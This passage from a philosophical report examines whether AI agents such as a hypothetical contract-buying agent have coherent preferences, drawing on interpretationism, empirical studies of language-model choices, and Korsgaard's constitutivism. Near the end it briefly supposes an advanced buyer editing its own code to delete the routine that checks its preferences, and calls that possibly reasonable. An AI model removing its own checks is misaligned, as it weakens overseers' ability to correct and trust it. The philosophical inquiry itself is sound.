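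One way to test what the agent itself cares about, as Dreier asks, is to let the buying agent pay a credit to have contract D, which is worse than A on every criterion, listed as the only alternative to A. An agent that really wanted to outscore rejected contracts would be tempted, because A would then win on all three criteria. The buying agent would not be tempted, because it compares whatever two contracts it receives and doesn't care which two they are. Counting wins is its method of comparing contracts, not its goal, so by Dreier's standard its preferences really are circular and it is irrational. A more sophisticated buyer might pay to have D listed. Its preferences would then not be circular, but the firm would have even more reason to replace it.

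## Whether AI systems have preferences and can follow norms

So far this report has treated the buying agent's dispositions to choose as preferences. Some philosophers would object that an agent must be largely coherent to have any preferences. If they are right, a machine that always chose in circles would have no preferences, and so could not violate a norm on them.

### Reading attitudes off behaviour

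According to *interpretationism*, an agent has beliefs and desires when attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, imagined an interpreter who must work out what a stranger believes and wants from behaviour alone. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* uses a familiar example to show why the interpreter has to assume coherence. Tim intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge, so we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. We reject the alternative, that he believes the only beer is in the garage, because that belief would not explain his walk to the fridge. But this is a reason to reject it only if we assume that his beliefs, intentions and actions fit together.

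Davidson compared preferences with lengths. We can assign lengths to rods only because "longer than" is transitive. If we measured rod A as longer than B, B as longer than C, and C as longer than A, we would suspect the ruler or decide that we had been measuring something other than length. Davidson thought that when someone seems to have circular preferences, we should likewise doubt our reading of their choices before we doubt their rationality.

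David Lewis held that an agent's beliefs and desires are roughly those that best fit its behaviour as a whole. Daniel Dennett defended a related view, that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict what it will do. For example, we can predict a chess program's move by supposing that it wants to win.

The strictest interpretationist would say that an agent has beliefs and desires only if it satisfies every axiom of decision theory. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, thinks this is probably too strong, since human preferences may be intransitive. Almost everyone allows that an agent can have beliefs and desires despite a few local failures. The buying agent meets this looser standard. If price, delivery and warranty each ranked three contracts at random, its preferences among them would be circular only one time in eighteen, compared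 with one in four for an agent that tossed a coin for each pair. So an interpretationist can say that the buying agent has preferences and that its preferences among A, B and C are circular.

Davidson's method of interpretation might not work on every machine. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that the interpreter needs a subject that has beliefs and desires, or at least acts rationally. The AI systems we know may have nothing like desires, and only something analogous to beliefs. An AI system might also sort the world into categories for which we have no words. An interpreter without those categories could mistake the system's consistent ranking for a circular one, much as Maurice's preferences about trips look circular to anyone who ignores cowardice.

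### Worsnip's version

According to Worsnip, a set of attitudes is incoherent when anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them, and this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Being fully aware means knowing and consciously believing, without self-deception, that one has the attitudes. It doesn't require knowing that they violate any norm.

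Suppose a philosopher is deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television over the homeless seems callous. But he prefers television to the article, because he is tired and nobody is morally required to write articles. He can have all three preferences as long as he considers only two options at a time. If he sincerely announced all three together, he would sound as if he were joking. On Worsnip's account, if he could calmly hold all three in mind at once, they wouldn't be preferences in the full sense, only desires that each carry some weight in his decision.

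This treatment extends to the other norms. Someone who says "I intend to tell her, I can only do it by phoning today, and I don't intend to phone" doesn't really intend to tell her, though they may wish to. Akrasia is harder to treat this way, because people seem able to notice it in themselves and carry on. Worsnip replies that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the disposition to resolve akrasia is weaker than the disposition to resolve a contradiction between means and ends, so other things can block it more easily.

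The buying agent is not aware of its own preferences, so we have to ask what it would do if it were. Suppose an engineer adds a module that records each preference and lists all three for the agent whenever it compares contracts. If the agent then drops one, its earlier preferences were genuine and incoherent. If it reads the list and goes on choosing as before, Worsnip's account implies that it never had preferences in the full sense. If the engineer has locked its preferences, the agent could still be disposed to revise them, but the lock would prevent that disposition from having any effect.

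### How a condition can be broken

If an agent had to be perfectly coherent to have preferences, nobody could break the norm against circular preferences, because an agent whose attitudes formed a circle would not have preferences. Nobody could then deserve criticism for breaking the norm, and it would be odd to call it a norm. It would be similarly odd to speak of norms for the lengths of rods, since a rod cannot have a length it ought not to have.

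Interpretationists avoid this result by requiring only that an agent be coherent enough overall for us to ascribe preferences to it. Within that limit, any particular set of its preferences can still be circular and so violate the norm. Worsnip avoids it by making the condition a disposition to revise, which an agent can have without currently exercising it, as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. The philosopher violates the norm on Saturday morning because he hasn't put the three comparisons together.

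So a condition on having attitudes can also be a norm that an agent could break, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to obey it. If the buying agent became so erratic that no beliefs and desires explained what it did, it would stop having preferences, and someone would still have to show that it had a reason to avoid that outcome. Worsnip takes no position here on whether coherence has authority, and says that both sides of that debate could accept the account. With this account, engineers can call a buying agent's preferences incoherent without implying that it has a reason to fix them, because they are making a claim about what sort of attitudes those are.

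### What happens when researchers ask language models to choose

Interpretationism makes it partly an empirical question whether a language model has preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out the best-known test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

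P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

As models grew, their preferences among three outcomes became much less likely to form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used to fit them. The utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent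 of the time. Coherent preferences can still be appalling, as when GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Later researchers have reused the design. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) collected 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, at most about a tenth of the possible pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies), and these utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944. That accuracy is the evidence that the models' choices fit a ranking, because the fitting procedure produces a ranking from any data. It would produce one even from the buying agent's circular preferences among A, B and C, though any ranking of the three would get at least one of the agent's three choices wrong.

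### Orders, prompts and pooling

Language models often respond to features of a question that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first. Pooling the answers from both orders is meant to cancel this effect, but it also hides it. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent between them.

Pooling can also create transitivity that was never there. Suppose a language model does the firm's buying, and we ask it about each pair of contracts in one order and then in reverse:

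| Probability of choosing | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first column, the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the second column, it usually makes the opposite choice for each pair. The averages rank A above B and B above C, but the model didn't follow that ranking in either column.

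Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something like this in real models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. They presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They queried the models between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off, and read each answer's probability directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly.

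In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst of Grok's seven violations to the second least bad. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had tidy and very similar rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

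The circular preferences in this study are less damaging than they look, even though 40 per cent of sets failed. Each set contains 35 triples and fails if even one is circular. If circular triples occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5 per cent per triple would make 41 per cent of sets fail. That per-triple rate isn't far from the rate of under 1 per cent in *Utility Engineering*. The effect of order is a more serious problem. A model that ranks harms one way when we list them forwards and another way when we list them backwards may be coherent each time, but it is hard to say which ranking reflects its own preferences.

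One might reply that such a model has several rankings and uses a different one each time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this with choices about city populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and whom to sacrifice in an accident. Wasson and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any mixture of rankings could produce exactly the probabilities they observed, and only 13 of their 60 sets passed. The two results are compatible, because several rankings can predict choices better than one does, even if they don't fit the probabilities exactly.

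Models are more coherent when they reason before answering, and Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-reasoning models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". They also tried to induce emotions in models, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Both methods modestly lowered compliance with norms of coherence, and more intense emotions lowered it further. With reasoning on and no emotion induced, a small Qwen model switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became the larger of the two. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. A model like that may be fairly coherent under each emotional condition and still have no settled attitude to risk.

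### Goldstein's impossibility argument

Goldstein argued, when GPT-4 was a leading model, that no amount of scaling could make a language model's preferences transitive. The argument starts from the fact that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. Suppose those probabilities reflect uncertainty over four rankings:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
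| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A comes before B in the first and third rows, so the model gives a probability of 0.6 to answering "A" when choosing between A and B. By the same reasoning, it gives 0.6 to B over C and to C over A. If it always outputs the more likely answer, its choices go in a circle, even though every ranking in the table is transitive. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because the model's choices can then go in circles whenever it gives any weight to a second ranking.

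This explains well how circles can arise, but results from later models have weakened it as a prediction. A model that gives more than half its probability to one ranking, and always outputs the likelier answer, can't produce a circle, because that ranking wins every pair. Goldstein expected models to stay too uncertain for this, yet GPT-5.2 put at least 90 per cent on one side of every pair in half its sets. If answers are sampled instead, circles become rarer as the model puts more probability on one side of each pair. With 90 per cent on each pair, independent answers to three questions form a circle 9 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent this falls to about 1 per cent. The argument also assumes that the probabilities come from a consistent weighting of whole rankings, which Wasson and colleagues could rule out in 47 of 60 sets, so those models were incoherent in a different way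 from the one Goldstein described.

Goldstein allowed for one exception, which has become more important. The argument applies when someone asks each question in a fresh session. If the model has access to its earlier answers, it can make the next one consistent with them, so there might be an agent that exists for one conversation even if the underlying model isn't an agent. An AI system that reasons at length and keeps notes is closer to this exception than to the case Goldstein mainly had in mind.

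Goldstein also doubted that language models have beliefs and desires, on the ground that token probabilities explain their outputs better. But knowing that a model chose B because B had the highest probability doesn't let us predict how it will choose between two things we haven't asked about. A utility function that predicts 94 per cent of such choices correctly has the sort of success that Dennett thought justified talk of desires. Mazeika and colleagues also recovered utilities from the internal activity of models, more accurately in larger ones. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

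### What a choice test can show

Wasson and colleagues hold that if no ranking fits a model's choices, we have no grounds for saying that it weighs moral values, however good its explanations are. This is right if the inconsistency is widespread, but it is too strict if the choices contain only a single cycle. The philosopher with the free Saturday has such a cycle in his preferences, and he surely weighs his options, though badly.

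Passing a coherence test reveals less about whether a system has preferences than failing one does. A program that always picks the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet makes perfectly transitive and stable choices without caring about suppliers. A language model might also give coherent answers because it was trained on many decision theory textbooks. Further tests can rule out some of these possibilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model's odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when the menu grows to include an option that is clearly worse than both. If the odds change, the model's original answers depended on the menu as well as on the two options.

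A more direct test is whether preferences affect conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities that models revealed in pairwise choices and their behavior when the preferred outcomes were offered as incentives. If this result holds up, much of what choice tests measure may be skill at answering comparison questions. This worry applies less to the study by Wang and colleagues, because its models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

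Simple forced choices also can't reveal preferential gaps, because an agent with a gap will still answer if it has to. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing confidence as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete, but the phrasing of the question can also make a model confident. Thornley's test can tell a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option.

Finally, most of these tests present one pair of options at a time, in separate sessions. According to Worsnip, even a rational agent can have incoherent preferences under those conditions, because nothing brings the preferences together. It would be more revealing to show a model its own three circular choices in one conversation and see whether it changes one. A model can give the expected answer, that circular preferences are bad, without changing its own, so the test should also check whether it sticks to the change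 when the same choices come up later.

### Whether an optimising system can follow a norm

A model might pass all these tests because it conforms to the norms of coherence, even if the norms don't guide it. Sarma denies that norms can guide language models trained on human feedback. Every finite system sometimes malfunctions, Sarma argues, so a system that follows norms needs a monitor that detects when it is about to break one. If the monitor works by reasoning, it relies on the capacity that may be failing, so it needs another monitor, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the monitor must interrupt reasoning from outside, much as a watchdog timer resets a frozen computer. Training a model to refuse doesn't provide such a monitor, in Sarma's view, because a refusal is only one more factor in the model's calculation and a clever prompt can outweigh it.

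The regress shows that no system can check itself completely, but it still allows for a system that monitors itself imperfectly. People notice some of their mistakes by reasoning, miss others, and still count as following norms.

Sarma's treatment of human beings creates a further difficulty. Sarma holds that norms can guide us even though we were made by natural selection, which also optimises. Sarma's reason is that selection shaped our minds without determining each of their operations, and that we carry out the adaptations it left us with instead of calculating our fitness. But something similar seems true of a trained language model. Training adjusts the network to earn reward, and once training stops, the network runs without anything computing the reward. If this reasoning works for us, Sarma needs to explain why it doesn't work for the network.

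In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) thinks that some language models already have limited commitments to norms. On this account, a system is committed to an end if it keeps pursuing that end as well as it can when its limitations change, switching methods where necessary. A limitation can be anything about the system that hampers it, such as a shortage of memory or a misleading sentence in its prompt. Commitment comes in degrees. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to be polite. We can't rank a vegan who eats meat only when starving against one who eats it only to be polite, so Fleig-Goldstein compares the strength of two agents' commitments only when the circumstances in which one gives in are a proper subset of those in which the other does.

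Fleig-Goldstein's main example is arithmetic. GPT-3 would say that 3 + 3 is 6, but it might apologise and agree if a user replied that it was 7. GPT-4 stuck to 6. Sarma regards this kind of deference as a permanent result of training on approval, whereas Fleig-Goldstein takes GPT-4's resistance as a sign of a genuine though limited commitment to getting sums right. The account also explains some failures. An image generator that is asked for a room with no elephant, draws an elephant, apologises and draws another has only a very limited commitment to getting the picture right.

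The weak point is the claim that this capacity is enough for commitment. The tester chooses the end, and the system needn't represent it as something it ought to pursue. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system that can keep winning at chess in this way is committed to winning. Many people would say that such a program is extremely good at chess but that nothing about it is normative. The account offers a valuable measure of how robustly a system conforms, but an agent that follows a norm also treats its failures as mistakes.

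Sarma's view is hard to change with evidence, because it holds that outside observation can show that the alarm is absent but never that it is present. But Sarma also predicts that a model trained to stop inventing legal citations will still invent medical records or financial data, because it has learned to avoid particular violations and not to respect the norm behind them. Fleig-Goldstein's account allows a model to adapt in cases that its training didn't cover.

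Circular preferences would make a good test. Engineers could train a language model to find and repair circular preferences among packaging contracts, then give it circles among job applicants or delivery routes. They could limit how many options it can keep in view, tell it falsely that the circles are harmless, or reward it for leaving them alone. If the model stopped making repairs as soon as the conditions changed, Sarma's diagnosis would look right for that model. If it started keeping a written list when its memory ran short, rejected the false claim, and went on to repair new kinds of circles, it would be much harder to maintain that it had only learned to avoid certain outputs.

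The engineers could also find the internal state that registers a circle and suppress it, while leaving the model's expectation of reward unchanged. If the repairs then stop, noticing the circle helped cause them, as we would expect if the norm guided the model. If the repairs continue and vary only with how much approval the model expects, the model was making them to gain approval.

The original buying agent could do little of this. Even with ten times the memory and a week to decide, it would still compare contracts two at a time and make the same three choices.

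## Kantian constructivism and the conditions of agency

Even if a machine must be largely coherent to have preferences, it may have no reason to keep having them. Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, thinks that agents don't need such a reason, because they can't choose anything without already trying to be coherent. Her view is a form of *constitutivism*, on which some norms bind an agent because following them is part of being an agent. It is also a form of *constructivism*, on which truths about reasons depend on what follows from an agent's practical standpoint rather than on facts independent of any standpoint. If she is right, an agent has a reason to be coherent whether or not it cares about credits.

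### From willing an end to being one agent

Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) deals with means and ends, and her *Self-Constitution* (2009) extends the argument to the unity of the agent. The combined argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To will an end is more than to want it. It is to set oneself to bring the end about, and so to be its cause.
2. An agent can bring an end about only by using the causes available to it, which are the means.
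3. So willing an end includes committing oneself to the means. Someone who never intends to take any step towards an end only wishes for it.
4. A reflective agent has conflicting desires, and can step back from them and ask which to act on. To answer, it needs a principle of choice.
5. If it has no such principle and goes along with each desire in turn, it is a "mere heap" of impulses, and the movements that result are not its own doing.
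6. So a being that does not unify itself under principles does not act.
7. Nobody can opt out, because choosing not to act is itself an action. Whoever chooses anything is already trying to meet these standards.

The authority of the norms is supposed to resemble that of the standards for houses. A house has to shelter people, so anyone trying to build a house is trying to build a shelter, and a builder whose roof leaks has failed at their own task.

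In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard argues that Kant was wrong to suppose that desiring an end gives force to the instruction to take the means. Someone who longs to be fit but decides, on balance, not to pursue fitness has no reason to exercise. Someone with a duty to stay healthy does have a reason to exercise, even without a desire for health. An agent is committed to the means because it wills the end, in the sense of having adopted it.

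Adopting an end is also something an agent does, and Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) explains how this differs from something that merely happens in the agent. A person's beliefs that P and that if P then Q might cause a belief in Q without the person noticing any connection. The person then hasn't reasoned to Q, just as someone who falls off a cliff hasn't jumped. Similarly, a desire can suggest an action, but an agent acts only when it takes the desire as a reason.

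This is a demanding condition for a machine. The buying agent's program compares two contracts, and the result causes it to sign one. Nothing in the program takes the result as a reason, so on Korsgaard's account the agent probably doesn't will anything. It is harder to judge a system that lists considerations, assesses which of them matter, and settles on a plan. Korsgaard calls the nature of self-determination one of the deepest problems in philosophy, so we shouldn't expect a quick test for it in software.

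Wicked ends also pose a problem for the argument. If willing an end commits an agent to the means, then Jo, who intends to kill Jay, seems to have a reason to pick up the cleaver. English (2011) thinks Korsgaard's answer to Kolodny and Broome fails partly because it doesn't dispel this worry about bootstrapping. Korsgaard replies that the command to take the means holds only if the end and the means are both morally permissible. She can say this because she thinks nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless something also required us to have certain ends.

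That handles the cleaver case, but it makes the argument much more ambitious, because anyone who uses it to show that means-end coherence binds a machine must also accept that morality binds the machine. Few philosophers are convinced that morality follows from agency. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Wallace (2001) tries to explain the force of the means-end norm from weaker assumptions, by allowing that agents can commit themselves to ends they don't really endorse.

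### Heaps and leaking roofs

Step 5 is more vulnerable than the steps about means and ends. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, tests it on an example from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on her desire to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her. She needn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should do it again with another child. It is hard to deny that she acts, even though she follows no general principle.

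Korsgaard replies that someone who identifies with desires one at a time can only think the empty thought "I am the one acting on the desire I am acting on". But the mother can describe her desire as a mother's desire to keep her child while caring only about this instance of it, just as a child may want one particular blanket and refuse an identical one.

The critical notice also gives a reason to doubt that principles are as special as step 5 requires. An agent can step back from a principle, just as it can from a desire, and see it as one more force at work within itself. Most people avoid stepping back endlessly by stopping at some point and acting as best they can.

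Another problem is that if a being without principles doesn't act, it seems nobody could ever act irrationally. Korsgaard answers that agency comes in degrees, and that a house with a leaking roof is still a house. She had already proposed, in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), that an action is good when the agent chooses it in a way that unifies the agent. Such unity does come in degrees, but step 5 appears to allow only an agent with a principle or a heap without one. It doesn't show that an agent whose principle unifies it badly is any less of an agent, so Korsgaard needs a further argument for that.

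The idea of unity is clearer for groups. If Canada's foreign minister, rather than a Canadian pundit, demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada has made the demand, because its constitution gives the minister that role. Many AI systems also have parts whose outputs can conflict. Suppose one model proposes purchases, another checks the budget and a third looks for fraud. The system as a whole seems to make a decision only if something settles which model's output counts. But a single line of code could settle that, so this sort of unity requires very little.

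### How much coherence an agent needs

If the argument works, it yields means-end coherence and some unity of will. Korsgaard denies that it also yields a requirement to maximise. In *The Myth of Egoism*, she finds it implausible that an agent must aim at the greatest satisfaction of its desires to succeed in willing. She thinks that even the advice to choose efficient means and handle risk sensibly comes from the need to balance several projects, because whatever an agent uses for one is unavailable for the rest. A buyer with a single project and unlimited credits would have no reason to economise.

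The argument doesn't yield independence either. Someone with the common preferences in the Allais choices can still will an end and take the means. They can also follow a principle, since Buchak's rule is as general as the rule of maximising expected utility. Unity even seems to favour one way of violating independence. A resolute chooser, which violates it, is more unified than a sophisticated chooser, which doesn't trust its later self.

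An agent also doesn't need complete preferences. Korsgaard, in *The Activity of Reason*, asks why we should expect reasons to favour one action in every case if they are only considerations for and against. An agent needs some way to settle what to do, but it can do so without ranking all its options. Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps would be enough, as would a rule of referring hard cases to a manager.

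Korsgaard's argument counts against circular preferences when they prevent an agent from carrying out what it has willed, but gives little reason to reject them otherwise. The buying agent applies the same rule to every pair of contracts, so it isn't acting on one impulse after another. But its rule doesn't select one when all three contracts are available, and when a broker offers it swaps, each purchase undoes an earlier one. These failures would hinder an agent that had set itself to supply the firm with boxes for a year. Korsgaard would probably say that the original buying agent has no will for its circular preferences to divide.

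### Making sense to oneself

David Velleman proposes a different aim as the mark of agency. In his view, agents want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what makes sense to them. For example, someone who is halfway up the stairs and can't remember why usually stops. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) lists this aim of self-understanding, along with Korsgaard's imperatives, among the requirements that philosophers claim to have found in the nature of agency.

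Velleman also uses the aim to explain the authority of the decision axioms. When an agent's preferences satisfy them, one set of utilities and probabilities describes all its choices, and the agent can understand each choice as fitting that description. It therefore has a reason to satisfy the axioms even if it never meets a broker. The gain in simplicity can be large. With 500 options, an agent with no overall ranking might have to keep track of 124,750 separate preferences, one for each pair, while an agent with a ranking needs only 500 positions.

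But choices can be intelligible without a ranking. "I take the contract that wins on two criteria out of three" explains everything the buying agent does, and it is shorter than a list of utilities. "I didn't want to risk losing a certain million" makes sense of the usual first choice in Allais's example. An agent that wants to understand itself has a reason to have preferences with some pattern, but expected utility is only one such pattern.

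A machine may also lack the aim itself. A language model can explain its behaviour fluently, but Velleman's agent chooses an action partly because it will be able to explain it. An engineer could produce something similar by rewarding a system for predicting its own decisions, which would give the system a motive to keep its preferences coherent. The buying agent has no picture of itself, so on Velleman's account its circular preferences violate no norm that binds it.

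### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's 2006 objection applies to both Korsgaard and Velleman. Even if every agent aims at unity or self-understanding, someone could reply, "Then I'm not an agent. I'm a *shmagent*," meaning something very like an agent but without the aim that constitutivists say agents must have. Unless there is a reason to be an agent instead of a shmagent, it is hard to see why anyone should care about that aim. If there is such a reason, constitutivism hasn't explained where it comes from. Similarly, someone content to build a shed has no reason to meet the standards for houses.

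Luca Ferrero and others reply that agency is inescapable in a way that building houses is not. A builder can ask whether to build a house or a shed without already building either, but nobody can ask whether to be an agent without already being one, because asking what one has reason to do is an exercise of agency. As Walden explains the idea, we may be able to be something other than agents, but this isn't possible from the point of view of someone deciding how to live.

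Enoch objects that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't show that one has a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to try to win. A constructivist can reply that the prisoner can at least think about something other than chess, while anyone who demands a reason is already exercising agency. This is a fair reply to people who actually raise Enoch's objection. It shows that their question is odd, but it doesn't give them the reason they asked for.

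Walden describes a related charge that constitutivists equivocate, using a very broad conception of agency when they argue that it is inescapable and a richer, optional one when they derive norms from it. The buying agent, for example, satisfies List's minimal definition of an agent, but it never does what step 4 requires, which is to step back from its dispositions and ask which of them to act on.

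Engineers can therefore ask Enoch's question about a machine they haven't yet built, and they will often have good reason to build the shmagent, which may be cheaper and easier to predict. Ferrero claims only that whoever asks the question is an agent, so the buying agent, which doesn't ask it, isn't a counterexample. But the argument from inescapability is limited, because norms that are inescapable for those who deliberate don't bind a system that doesn't deliberate or give it a reason to start.

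A system could also stop being an agent. Suppose a more advanced buyer does deliberate, can edit its own code, and works out that a fixed table of responses would buy boxes more cheaply than it does. While it is deciding whether to replace itself with the table, it has to connect means to ends and keep its plans consistent, or it will never reach a decision. But those norms don't require it to remain an agent, and if cheap boxes are its overriding end, they require it to install the table.

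Korsgaard's answer depends on the moral part of her theory. She argues that anyone who values anything must also value the capacity for rational choice, since nothing would have value without it. The advanced buyer would then have a reason not to destroy its own capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), critics object that what makes a thing valuable need not be valuable itself. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument might not rule out a smaller alteration. The buyer could keep its capacity to deliberate and delete only the routine that checks its preferences for circles. It would then be a slightly worse agent, but still an agent, and it might reasonably think the saving worthwhile.

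### One body and many copies

Korsgaard's earlier article *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) gives a more practical reason for unity. It discusses people whose brain hemispheres can act separately because surgeons have disconnected them. One man tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. If the two hemispheres send conflicting signals to the same limbs, neither gets anything done. Korsgaard concludes that you are one person at any given time because you must act and have only one body to act with.

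Something similar unifies a person over time. Careers and friendships take years, so the person who begins one needs the cooperation of whoever will occupy the same body later. Korsgaard also thinks deliberation requires a kind of unity, because people who deliberate regard themselves as something over and above their desires, which chooses among those desires. None of this depends on a soul or any other deep fact about identity. She compares a person to a state, which exists when people who share a territory adopt a way of making decisions together.

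She allows that different technology could produce agents of a different size. If people replaced their bodies with a replica every year, the whole series could still carry out plans and would count as one person. But in a note she denies that many simultaneous copies would be one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary teletransporter, which scans travellers and re-creates them somewhere else; the equivalent for software is copying a file.

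Suppose a language model does the firm's buying, with 300 copies serving 300 warehouses. The copies rank the contracts differently because they saw them in different orders. One signs A, another signs B and a third signs C, and every warehouse gets its boxes. No single body has to carry out conflicting orders, so the practical necessity that Korsgaard describes never arises. The copies are no more incoherent than 300 human buyers who disagree. In experiments like that of Wasson and colleagues, the order of the options changed a model's ranking from one session to the next. On Korsgaard's account, such results show an incoherent agent only if the sessions belong to a single agent.

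The necessity returns once the copies share something they can't use in incompatible ways. If the firm wants one contract for all its warehouses, copies that each sign their own will frustrate one another, much as the two hemispheres did. They need a procedure for deciding, such as a lead copy or a shared log. Adopting one would make them a larger agent, in the way that citizens become a state. A majority vote would be a poor choice, since it can produce a cyclic ranking from 300 transitive ones.

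Neither the hardware nor the model's weights determine which thing has to be coherent. It could be a ten-minute session, which has to produce one answer, or the whole fleet of copies, and two agents could become one if their budgets were merged. The project the copies share may also belong only to the firm. A copy has its own reason to coordinate with the others if it wills the joint result, and being one of 300 identical copies doesn't guarantee that it does.

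Thompson, in *Body as unity of action*, complains that Korsgaard's later work neglects the body's role in unifying agency. For machines, Korsgaard's earlier argument is more helpful because it concerns things an engineer can identify, such as shared tools and deadlines.

Korsgaard also holds that people can change drastically and remain themselves if they bring the change about, whereas a change that outsiders impose can break the continuity that matters for remaining the same person. A system that decided to revise its own preferences could therefore remain the same agent, and its earlier plans could still be its own. If the firm retrained it without involving it, the new version might have no more reason to finish those plans than a new employee has to keep a predecessor's resolutions.

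### Agency that depends on others

Walden draws on Elijah Millgram's comparison of theories of action to styles of computer programming. Structured programming was an invention, and it would be silly to argue that programs had always been structured by nature, or that every program must be in COBOL. Millgram suggests that the structure of action is likewise a design problem with many possible solutions. The comparison is almost literal for artificial agents, because an engineer can choose how a system forms plans and when it reconsiders them. Norms derived from one design may not apply to another.

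Walden concludes that agency, like art, is an essentially contested kind. People who disagree about whether something is art are partly working out what art should be, and they can't settle it by consulting a fixed definition. If agency is like this, whether a machine is an agent depends partly on whether others come to accept what it does as action. Walden thinks this undermines the traditional forms of constitutivism but leaves room for a new one.

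Samuel gives other people a more direct role. Samuel thinks that Korsgaard explains why norms matter to agents, by deriving them from agency itself, but has trouble explaining how people can owe things to each other. Someone who privately resolves to smile at strangers, and then forgets, has not wronged any stranger. If all my obligations come from my need to unify myself, my obligations to you begin to look like that resolution.

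Samuel's remedy, which goes back to J. G. Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, is that agency consists in relations of mutual recognition. On their view, nothing is an agent until it actually stands in such relations, whereas Korsgaard requires only that it could stand in them if there were other agents. Samuel doubts that we can deduce moral rules from recognition the way Korsgaard tries to deduce them from self-government, and prefers to look at how recognition develops in actual forms of social life.

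The buying agent is not an agent on this view, because suppliers with a grievance complain to the firm and the buying agent holds nobody to account. A system would come closer to being an agent if suppliers addressed it directly, and if it answered for its conduct and expected them to answer for theirs. If such a system expressed circular preferences, it would owe someone an explanation, which is different from failing to be unified.

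Samuel's view requires recognition to be mutual, so people who scold their chatbots, as many already do, don't thereby make them agents. The machine must also recognise the person as someone who can make claims on it. This requirement answers the objection that the view makes agency too easy to confer, but we would want to know what gives a machine the capacity to recognise others. That capacity already looks a good deal like agency, so the view seems to presuppose what it was supposed to explain.

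### Kantian rules without Kantian agents

Some writers want machines to follow Kant's rules whether or not the machines are agents in Kant's sense. McDonald's *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program a version of Kantian ethics into machines using deontic modal logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that a system could instead form a maxim, a statement of what it proposes to do and why, and test whether everyone could act on it as a universal law.

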